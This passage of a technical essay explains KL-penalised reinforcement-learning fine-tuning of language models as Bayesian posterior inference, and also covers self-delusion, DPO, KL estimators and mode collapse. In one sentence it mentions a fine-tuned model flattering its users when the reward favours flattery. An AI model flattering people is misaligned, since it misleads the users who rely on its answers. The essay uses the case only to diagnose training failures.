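The two updates agree when that factor is the same for every possible θ, so that the expert's choice gives no information about θ. They also agree when the model observes θ directly, and they nearly agree when its other observations are informative enough to identify θ. Intervening requires knowing what causes what. For example, if someone put the prize in whichever box the model chose, a prediction that the prize is there would be correct.

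The paper's second example shows that conditioning can strengthen a belief when the evidence should weaken it. One of five slot-machine arms pays 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others pays 25 per cent of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is the best should fall, and it does fall, from 20 to 8 per cent, if the model treats its pull as an intervention. If the model conditions on the pull, the belief rises to 33 per cent, because the model counts its own pull as an expert's recommendation. The paper prints three sample runs of 20 pulls for each update. The conditioning model settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs, while the intervening model found the best arm in all three.

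Updating on success can introduce the same mistake. Ortega and colleagues note that choosing a goal is an action, so an agent that conditions on reaching the goal forms a false belief about its task. In the problem with one unknown action, an agent that chooses that action and conditions on success at β = 1 raises its belief that the action gives a reward of +2 from 50 to 98 per cent. K-learning uses the same average to choose an action, but it leaves the belief at 50 per cent until the agent receives the reward.

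Treating the model's own actions as interventions also leads back to Thompson sampling. The model's next action comes from the expert's policy averaged over the model's beliefs about θ. This gives each action the same probability as Thompson sampling, which draws one θ from those beliefs and does what the expert would do. An imitator that handles its own actions correctly therefore explores without an added bonus. It draws a new θ at every step, which suits the slot machines because each pull provides new information. In the chain of states, this would amount to tossing a coin at every state, so Thompson sampling keeps one draw for a whole episode there.

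### Evidence of self-delusion in language models

Much of a language model's training text was written by people who knew things they did not state in it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Writers in the training data who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if its guess were established.

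*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either displayed or hidden. A model's own answer contains no new information about the city, so displaying it should change nothing. Without outside advice, the model's confidence in its first answer matched the ideal almost exactly when the answer was hidden (a score of 0.001) but was much too high when it was visible (0.210), and the model never changed a visible answer.

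Simple copying does not explain the effect. In a separate task where the right answer was easy to find, the researchers showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was shown its real answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. All of these models were well behind the frontier by late 2026.

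Other tests put mistakes into a model's history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. This is consistent with self-delusion, but also with the simpler explanation that a model trained to continue text continues a pattern of errors.

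### Does training on its own outputs cure it?

Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model on its own actions should reduce self-delusion. The model chose those actions without access to θ, so the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the same for every θ, and conditioning on the actions gives the same result as intervening. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains on the model's own outputs, so it should reduce self-delusion as a side effect.

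The data must also include the results of those actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added to the next training corpus, relearning from it will confirm the model's delusions. Douglas and colleagues labelled each attempt with whether it had succeeded.

One test of the argument used a padlock of 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game, and the experts in the training data knew all 15. A small transformer trained on the experts' games learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though it was guessing. Training on its own games made its predictions more accurate, cutting delusion, measured as a KL divergence between predicted and true success, from 1.386 to 0.177. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

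The same paper describes a related fault, in which the model is wrong about its own future behaviour. In a three-round card game, playing diamonds every time always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Among random players who win, two thirds started with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond go on to lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would play perfectly after a diamond. Repeated training on its own wins removes the fault, raising the share of diamond openings from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths.

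The evidence from language models is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors inserted into a model's reasoning substantially reduced the success of every model tested except DeepSeek's R1, which also learned to reason by reinforcement learning and could restart its reasoning from a sound point.

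Douglas and colleagues would predict both results, but Sinha and colleagues offer a second explanation. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors in those answers did not affect them. Deleting the history also reduced the problem in models without this training.

Later work found the weakness in a wider range of models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems and found that performance fell by 10 to 20 per cent. The models' new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that even models that are confident at first can follow earlier mistakes, though the strength of the effect varied. With two wrong turns in the history, the rank correlation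 between a model's accuracy on each problem with and without the errors was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of these experiments isolates self-delusion, because a wrong statement in the prompt can mislead a model no matter who wrote it. A sharper test would show a model the same uncertain claim twice, once as its own earlier guess and once as a note from someone who had access to the answer. A model that handles its actions correctly should become more confident only in the second case.

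## How to write language model fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The examples of lifts, gambles and hidden prizes caused trouble because something outside the policy was random or unknown. A language model that writes a single answer avoids most of this trouble. For this case, Korbak and colleagues prove that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is exactly the posterior, which is the cleanest result for the posterior view.

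Korbak and colleagues begin with the case where there is no penalty. The best policy then always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly and the algorithm explores without fault. They regard this as a flaw in the objective, because a language model is supposed to produce a range of text.

### From penalised reward to posterior

Take one prompt, and let $x$ be a complete answer to it. The penalised objective for a policy π is

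$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The proposed optimum is the posterior

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big),\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the posterior:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

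If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the other term is zero only when π equals the posterior π*, so the posterior is the unique best policy. Any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from the posterior.

This divergence measures the distance to the target, whereas the one in the penalty measures the distance to the model that training started from.

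Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the equivalence still holds when the choice of policies is restricted. A neural network may be unable to represent the posterior, but maximising the objective still means finding the closest policy the network can represent, as measured by the divergence in this direction.

Dividing the objective by β gives the lower bound that variational inference maximises. This bound is at most log Z. If rewards don't exceed zero, log Z is the log probability that an answer from the reference model counts as good. The KL penalty follows from the same derivation, so we don't need to add it separately to keep the model fluent.

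### Three answers at two temperatures

The answers about the sky had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We can now give them rewards of 0, 1 and 2 without changing the posterior.

At β = 1, $Z$ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 2.15, and the posterior is again 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.25, the exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, and the posterior is 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95.

| β | Policy | Average reward | KL from reference model (nats) | Objective | KL to posterior (nats) |
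|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | Posterior | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | Always the clear answer | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| 0.25 | Posterior | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Always the clear answer | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 0.06 |

In every row, the objective plus β times the last column gives the same total for a given temperature: 0.77 at β = 1 and 1.44 at β = 0.25. Always giving the clear answer is worse than no training at β = 1 but almost ideal at β = 0.25. So whether a model that always gives its best answer is close to the posterior depends on β.

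### Why the identity is exact for text

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so fine-tuning it is a multi-step decision problem. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. These dynamics are deterministic, so conditioning on success cannot produce optimism about chance events outside the model's control, and exact inference gives the same result as Levine's correction.

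The posterior over whole answers also gives a rule for each token. *GIST* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, defines $Z(s)$ as the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the ways the reference model might continue a partial text $s$. The posterior probability of a token $a$ is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{Z(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

This is the backward message from the robot example, with text in place of corridors.

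Suppose the vague answer begins with "It" and the other two begin with "Light". The reference model starts with "Light" 40 per cent of the time, and one in four of those answers is the clear one. At β = 1, the average of the exponentials after "Light" is therefore 0.75 × 2.72 + 0.25 × 7.39 = 3.89, while after "It" the average is 1. The posterior starts with "Light" 72 per cent of the time, and 47.5 per cent of those answers are the clear one. Multiplying these two percentages again gives the clear answer a probability of 34 per cent.

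The soft value of "Light" is log 3.89 = 1.36, which is higher than the reference model's average reward after that word, 1.25. In the gamble, a soft value above the average reward was a mistake because the agent couldn't improve the odds. Here the model chooses the later words itself, and the posterior raises the probability of a higher-reward continuation from 25 to 48 per cent.

### Choosing the target and reaching it

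Korbak and colleagues divide alignment into modelling and inference, terms borrowed from probabilistic programming. Modelling is deciding which distribution the developer wants, and inference is working out how to produce answers from it.

The division helps diagnose failures. If a fine-tuned model flatters its users, the reward may favour flattery, and so the posterior does too. Alternatively, the posterior may be fine, but training may have failed to approximate it well. Approximating the posterior more closely would fix the second problem but make the first worse.

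Exponentiated reward is only one way to define a target. The table applies four of them to the same reference model.

| What the developer asks for | Factor on the reference probability | Vague | Muddled | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reward, at β = 1 | $\exp(r)$ | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Never a vague answer | 0 for vague, 1 otherwise | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| A clear answer half the time | 9 for clear, 1 otherwise | 33% | 17% | 50% |
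| More of what the model already favours | Its own probability | 78% | 20% | 2% |

The second row is a filter that removes the vague answer and keeps the other two in their original ratio of three to one. Dymetman shows that a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones leads to the same target distribution as β shrinks towards zero. For such rewards, he suggests choosing the desired share of right answers and calculating β from it. If the muddled and clear answers both count as right, the reference model is right 40 per cent of the time, and raising that to 99 per cent requires a β of about 0.2.

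The third row comes from distributional control, which *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) developed before the Bayesian account of fine-tuning appeared. In the paper's example, every text has to be about sports and half of the texts have to mention a female character. The second requirement applies to the collection as a whole, because a single text either mentions a female character or doesn't. Among all the distributions that meet both requirements, the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

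The solution has the same form as the posterior. A reward of log 9 (about 2.2) for clear answers, with β = 1, would produce the same row of the table. The right reward depends on how often the reference model already gives clear answers, so the method estimates it from the model's samples. A developer who knows what proportion they want doesn't have to guess the reward.

The last row uses no outside reward. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes methods that sample from the original distribution raised to a power. Squaring the probabilities is equivalent to using the model's own log probability as the reward at β = 1. This may help when the model's most probable answers are good, but here it mostly produces vague answers.

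Choosing a hard filter as the target rules out one of the standard ways of approximating it, so the choice of target is not quite as independent of the approximation method as Korbak and colleagues hold. Suppose the target is the filter in the second row, and a network still gives the vague answer once in a thousand times. The KL divergence from the network to the filter is infinite, because the network sometimes gives an answer that the filter excludes. In the opposite direction, the divergence can be as small as 0.001 nats. Dymetman points out that ordinary language models give every text some probability, so nobody can train one by minimizing the first divergence.

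### Training towards the posterior

Proximal policy optimisation with a KL penalty draws answers from the current policy and scores each of them by

$$r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

Training then makes the answers that did better than expected more likely. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) repeats a proof that the gradient of this objective, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is −β times the gradient of the KL divergence from policy to posterior. Moving the parameters in the direction that increases the objective therefore reduces the divergence.

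The algorithm also limits how far the policy can move from its previous version in a single update. This limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it is part of the inference procedure. It affects how training approaches the posterior, while the reference model, the reward and β determine what the posterior is. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) likewise attributes the form of the posterior to the objective rather than to any algorithm.

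Some developers set β to zero, which removes the KL term, so the formula for the posterior no longer applies. If several answers earn the maximum reward, a model that always gives one of them then scores as well as a model that varies among them. A reader would therefore need to know whether a model's developers used the KL penalty before accepting that the model is a posterior.

Distributional control minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from the target to the policy. In the version by Khalifa and colleagues, a sampling model generates texts, and each text is weighted in training in proportion to its target probability divided by its probability under the sampling model. Texts that the target favours but the sampling model rarely generates therefore get large weights. The sampling model starts as the original model, and the trained policy replaces it whenever the policy is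 closer to the target.

Kruszewski and colleagues note that this reduces to rejection-sampling fine-tuning if the target is a filter and all the samples come from the original model. Imitating successful attempts is therefore another way to infer a posterior, using a different divergence from the one in reinforcement learning.

They tested a family of divergences between these two on proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Versions near the distributional-control end were most likely to find at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, while versions near the reinforcement learning end were most likely to succeed on a single attempt. Every version had the same filter as its target, so these differences came from the divergence used for inference.

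Korbak and colleagues use distributional control to argue that the divergence must be what makes the usual recipe succeed, since reinforcement learning without the KL term makes models degenerate, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. But we can also describe the recipe as reward maximisation with the modified score above, and the two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, so the algebra can't show which one explains the success. They reply that this score depends on the policy being trained, and that nothing in reinforcement learning justifies choosing it. That's a fair point about motivation, but their explanation of the recipe's success now looks weaker, because some developers train reasoning models without the penalty and get higher accuracy, though often with less variety.

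Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds a method that starts during pretraining. Developers label each piece of pretraining text as good or bad. These labels work like return labels, and at run time the user requests "good". The target is again a posterior, but the prior is the distribution of internet text, whereas in fine-tuning it is an already trained model. In tests with prompts designed to extract personal information, this model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model fine-tuned on the same kind of feedback reached after one.

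Korbak also applies the updates in sequence, so the posterior from one stage of training becomes the prior for the next. The reference model in reinforcement learning is therefore already the result of conditioning, and the "prior" may include a good deal of earlier human feedback.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model from training on human feedback by running the posterior formula backwards.

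The equation that gave the reward in terms of the posterior is the starting point. The method puts the policy being trained in the place of π*, so that the policy's own probabilities define a reward. It combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers answer $x^+$ to answer $x^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x^+)-r(x^-))$, where σ is the logistic function. The term β log Z is the same for both answers and cancels. That matters because computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible answer. The training loss is

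$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)}\right)\right],$$

averaged over pairs in which someone preferred $x^+$.

In the sky example, the clear answer's reward exceeds the vague one's by 2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose it 88 per cent of the time. Before training, both log ratios are zero, so the policy predicts an even split. At the posterior for β = 1, the log ratios are log(0.343/0.1) = 1.23 for the clear answer and log(0.279/0.6) = −0.77 for the vague one. These differ by 2, so the policy now also predicts 88 per cent.

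If there are enough comparisons, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the network is flexible, the loss is lowest at the same posterior as before. This can fail when there are too few comparisons. For example, if people only compare the vague answer with the muddled one, the loss determines the ratio of those two answers' probabilities but doesn't constrain the clear answer, which could end up with almost no probability or nearly all of it. The reinforcement learning objective avoids this problem in principle because it scores whatever the policy writes.

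Solving the formula for the reward also shows a weakness in the claim that a model is a posterior. Any policy that gives nonzero probability to exactly the same answers as the reference model is the exact posterior for some reward, namely β times the log of the ratio between their probabilities. This is true even of a model ruined by a bug in the training code. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a version of this for single tokens, in which a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The claim is informative only if whoever makes it specifies the reward, β and the reference model beforehand, and then compares the trained model's probabilities with the ones these imply.

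### Sampling from the posterior at run time

A developer can also change how the model produces answers without changing its parameters. The simplest method is rejection sampling, where a program draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with a probability that depends on its reward, and otherwise tries again. Keeping the three answers with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1 samples exactly from the posterior at β = 1 and takes 3.4 attempts on average. At β = 0.25, it takes 9.5. When answers are long and rarely good, rejection sampling takes too many attempts to be practical.

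Sequential Monte Carlo saves computation by evaluating answers before they are complete. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies it to reasoning, with the reference model as the prior. The algorithm keeps many partial answers, called particles. It extends each one, weights it by how promising it looks, and then resamples, which duplicates promising particles and drops poor ones.

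With 1,000 particles in the sky example, about 600 start with "It" and 400 with "Light". The ideal weights are the values of $Z(s)$ found earlier, 1 and 3.89. Resampling with these weights leaves about 279 particles that start with "It" and 721 that start with "Light". When the answers are complete, a second round of weighting brings the shares of the three answers to 28, 38 and 34 per cent.

The weights are hard to compute exactly because $Z(s)$ depends on every possible continuation, so real systems use a learned estimate called a twist function.

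Hu and colleagues use a learned value to adjust the odds of each token directly. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, this raised the average harmlessness score from −6.47 to 16.25, as judged by a reward model not used in training. They then adjusted only the tokens the model was most uncertain about. Strong base models steered on as few as 20 per cent of tokens matched or beat fully fine-tuned versions.

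The result is not really a sample from the posterior, because the method considers only the few most likely tokens and leaves most positions untouched. It is also designed to estimate the average future reward, whereas the posterior requires the soft value. In the sky example, using the average changes little, giving "Light" 70 per cent instead of 72.

Run-time methods let a developer test a target distribution before training a model on it. If samples from an accurate approximation of the posterior are bad, the reward, the temperature or the reference model needs to change, and a better training algorithm won't help. Run-time methods also work on models whose parameters the developer can't alter. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence for such models, sampling from the posterior that reinforcement learning would have trained the model towards.

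### What the view leaves unexplained

Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives little guidance on practical settings, including the choice of β. They also say it doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model during training on human feedback, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

The posterior formula partly explains the observed curve. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the posterior's average reward exceeds the reference model's by exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between them. This holds for every β, so a series of posteriors at lower and lower temperatures would trace the curve. But Bai and colleagues measured a policy in the middle of training, and the formula describes only the optimum of training. The training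 algorithm would have to keep the policy near that series of posteriors, and the Bayesian account doesn't explain why it would.

Korbak's thesis adds that researchers don't understand well how inference methods differ in the behaviour they encourage, and suggests studying whether some methods favour agentic behaviour. If all the methods reached the same posterior exactly, they would produce the same answers with the same probabilities, so any such difference would have to come from errors in approximating that posterior.

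## How to check whether training reaches the posterior

If methods with the same target train models that behave differently, at least one of them must miss the posterior. A tester with access to both the trained model and the reference model can check a particular case. If the trained model matches the posterior, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model rises linearly with the answer's reward, with slope 1/β. The tester can therefore sample answers to a prompt, score them, compute their probabilities under both models and plot the log ratio against the reward.

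The earlier model that learned to give the clear answer 97 per cent of the time, the muddled one 2 per cent and the vague one 1 per cent fails this test. The rewards rise in equal steps, so the log ratios should too. Instead they rise by 1.4 from vague to muddled and by 5.0 from muddled to clear, which no value of β can produce.

A failed test doesn't show what went wrong, and outsiders rarely have the reference model's probabilities. Details of the training can help with both problems.

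### Training without a penalty

The formula for the posterior doesn't apply if β was zero, which is common. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO from 2025, leave out the KL penalty, and Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, describe training on reward alone as a standard approach for tasks with checkable answers. But the algorithm's name isn't enough to tell whether β was zero, since Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran Dr. GRPO with β = 0.005.

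Recipes without a penalty usually still clip each update, as proximal policy optimisation does. The current policy writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm then adjusts the parameters, often several times, using that batch. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. If $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better than expected the answer scored, the algorithm maximises

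$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. A token from a good answer stops earning anything extra once its probability has grown by 20 per cent, and a token from a bad answer once its probability has shrunk by 20 per cent. This removes an incentive but doesn't set a hard limit, because adjustments for other tokens can still push the ratio further. If the algorithm makes only one adjustment per batch, ρ is exactly 1 when it computes the gradient, and clipping has no effect.

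Clipping limits how much the policy changes per batch, but not its total distance from the starting policy, which the KL penalty limits. Each batch starts the comparison afresh from the updated policy, so a token whose probability grows by 20 per cent per batch goes from 1 per cent to 95 per cent in 25 batches. No single step moves the policy by more than about 0.11 nats, but the final policy is 4.2 nats from where it started.

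A policy could in principle pass through a series of posteriors without any penalty. If every small update multiplied each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, the updates would add up to a posterior whose β depended on when training stopped. Ordinary gradient training takes a different path, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per answer, trained in tiny steps along the exact gradient of average reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

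$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

In the sky example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the average reward at the start is 0.5. The product $p_i a_i$ is −0.30 for the vague answer and 0.15 for each of the other two. Training therefore begins by multiplying the probabilities of the muddled and clear answers by the same factor, although the clear answer has twice the reward, so the policy leaves the series of posteriors at the first step.

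Each answer's push is multiplied by its probability, so common answers gain on rare ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu conclude that mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers, is inevitable even when several answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model gives right answer A 40 per cent of the time, right answer B 20 per cent and a wrong answer otherwise. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The posterior keeps A twice as common as B at every β, but under the equation above, A is about 8 times as common as B by the time 99 per cent of answers are right, and about 23 times as common at 99.9 per cent.

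The collapse is gradual in this idealised case because the push fades as wrong answers disappear. Real training also samples its answers, so the balance between A and B can drift by chance, and nothing in the objective restores it. The theorem covers objectives without a penalty, and adding one gives the objective a single optimum, at which A is still twice as common as B.

Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one even with a bonus for randomness, while the corrected version found all four. These probabilities don't depend on the reference model, so a model trained this way without a KL penalty isn't a posterior in the usual sense either.

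### Whether the penalty has the right gradient

A run can include a penalty and still not optimise the penalised objective. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models over whole answers, because there are too many possible answers, so algorithms estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues studied the two most common estimates. For each token, let $u$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. Then

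$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 10 per cent and the policy gives it 50 per cent. $K_1$ is 1.61 when the policy picks the word and −0.59 when it doesn't, while $K_3$ is 0.81 and 0.21 in the same two cases. Both average 0.51, the true divergence. Many developers prefer $K_3$ because it varies less.

An estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient, because changing the parameters alters both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in how often answers appear, while adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly, accounts only for the change in the estimate for each answer.

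| Estimate and where it goes | Average effect | Result when Shah and colleagues trained models |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | The exact gradient | Stable, with the best scores |
| $K_1$ in the loss | None, only added noise | Unstable in many runs |
| $K_3$ in the reward | A wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Reduces the divergence in the other direction, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

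The effect on a single word explains the collapse. Suppose training has lowered the word's probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A correct penalty should push it back up. $K_1$ does, because its value for that word is −2.30, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the reward. The value of $K_3$ is 6.70, so subtracting it lowers the reward for a word that the policy already uses too little. The word then becomes rarer still, and the next penalty is larger.

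Shah and colleagues trained the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, replacing $K_3$ in the loss with $K_1$ in the reward gave Qwen relative gains of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions. Llama's gains were 16 and 4 per cent. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also reports that $K_1$ worked better than $K_3$ in its method, on a smaller Qwen model.

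This matters for the Bayesian claim because GRPO popularised the version with $K_3$ in the loss. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the best policy when the penalty measures the divergence from the reference model to the policy:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)},$$

where the number Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. If each answer in the sky example were a single token, GRPO's penalty would lead to this policy. At β = 1, it gives the three answers 27, 25 and 48 per cent, where the posterior gives them 28, 38 and 34. Perfect training with this penalty would therefore fail the straight-line test.

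None of the four versions gives the exact gradient when an older copy of the policy writes the answers, as often happens in large training runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how to weight the samples to correct this in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. They report accuracy up to 6 percentage points above DAPO's on competition mathematics. But their method also limits the weights and updates the reference model during training. The gain therefore can't be credited to the corrected penalty alone, and the final policy isn't a posterior from the original prior.

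### When the target itself is narrow

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may look as though training went wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it may be what the objective asked for. At the posterior, the log odds between two answers are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the posterior makes the higher-scoring answer $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$, times as probable as the other. A reward model's scores for two good poems could easily differ by 0.1 even if neither poem is better.

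When two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β can determine which answer is more likely. In the sky example, the muddled answer is more likely when β is above 0.91, and the clear one is more likely below that.

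*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this. But the proof shows only that every answer that starts with some probability keeps some. GX-Chen and colleagues require all the high-reward answers to be likely. An answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ meets the first standard but will never appear in practice.

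*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes GRPO's loss of variety to the direction of the divergence, since minimising the divergence from policy to target favours settling on one good solution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is true only of policies too simple to match the target. They are right about the optimum, but training may stop well before reaching it. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments with Lean proofs, the choice of divergence did affect variety.

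An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a narrow target and faulty training both contribute to collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which was the more likely output before training. If 1 was much more likely at the start, the target is narrow too, and the runs that ended with 1 may be close to it. The runs that ended with 2 can't be close to the target, because the rewards were equal and the posterior would therefore have kept 1 more likely.

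Their solution, called MARA, changes the reward. It picks one good answer $z$ as an anchor, normally the one that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good answer $x$ the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

The extra reward exactly cancels the differences in probability that the reference model assigns to good answers. In the earlier example, B gets a bonus of β log 2 and ends up as common as A. With this reward, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The target is still a posterior, but the reward, which serves as the evidence, now depends on the prior, which is unusual for evidence.

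On a set of creative questions, MARA produced between 4.14 and 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. Its answers also scored higher on a reward model that wasn't used in training. By one measure, though, they varied less in meaning than the untrained model's answers.

How a tester asks for alternatives also affects how narrow a model appears. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give one diagnosis for a list of symptoms. In three separate attempts, 62 per cent of its diagnoses were distinct. When they asked the same model for three diagnoses in one response, 99 per cent were distinct. Training it to produce sets of diagnoses raised the share of correct diagnoses from 67 to 79 per cent, although that training also rewarded distinct answers. A model whose distribution is concentrated on one answer may therefore still be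 able to produce alternatives.

### Does the divergence explain the success?

Korbak and colleagues argued that the KL term must be what makes fine-tuning work, because reinforcement learning degenerates without it and minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning. Mittal and colleagues tested both halves of this argument, though that wasn't their purpose. They trained small models on mathematics with the same algorithm and varied only the objective. Some runs used a checker's reward without a penalty. Others used no reward and minimised the KL divergence from the policy to a sharpened copy of the original model, whose distribution is the original one raised to a power α and rescaled. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved at the end of training.

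| Objective | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| Reward only | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Reward with a KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| Divergence only, α = 1.25 | 61.7 | 38.5 |
| Divergence only, α = 4 | 19.8 | 9.2 |

In these runs, training on reward alone was stable and did better than training on reward with a penalty. The runs that collapsed were those that minimised a divergence to a strongly sharpened target.

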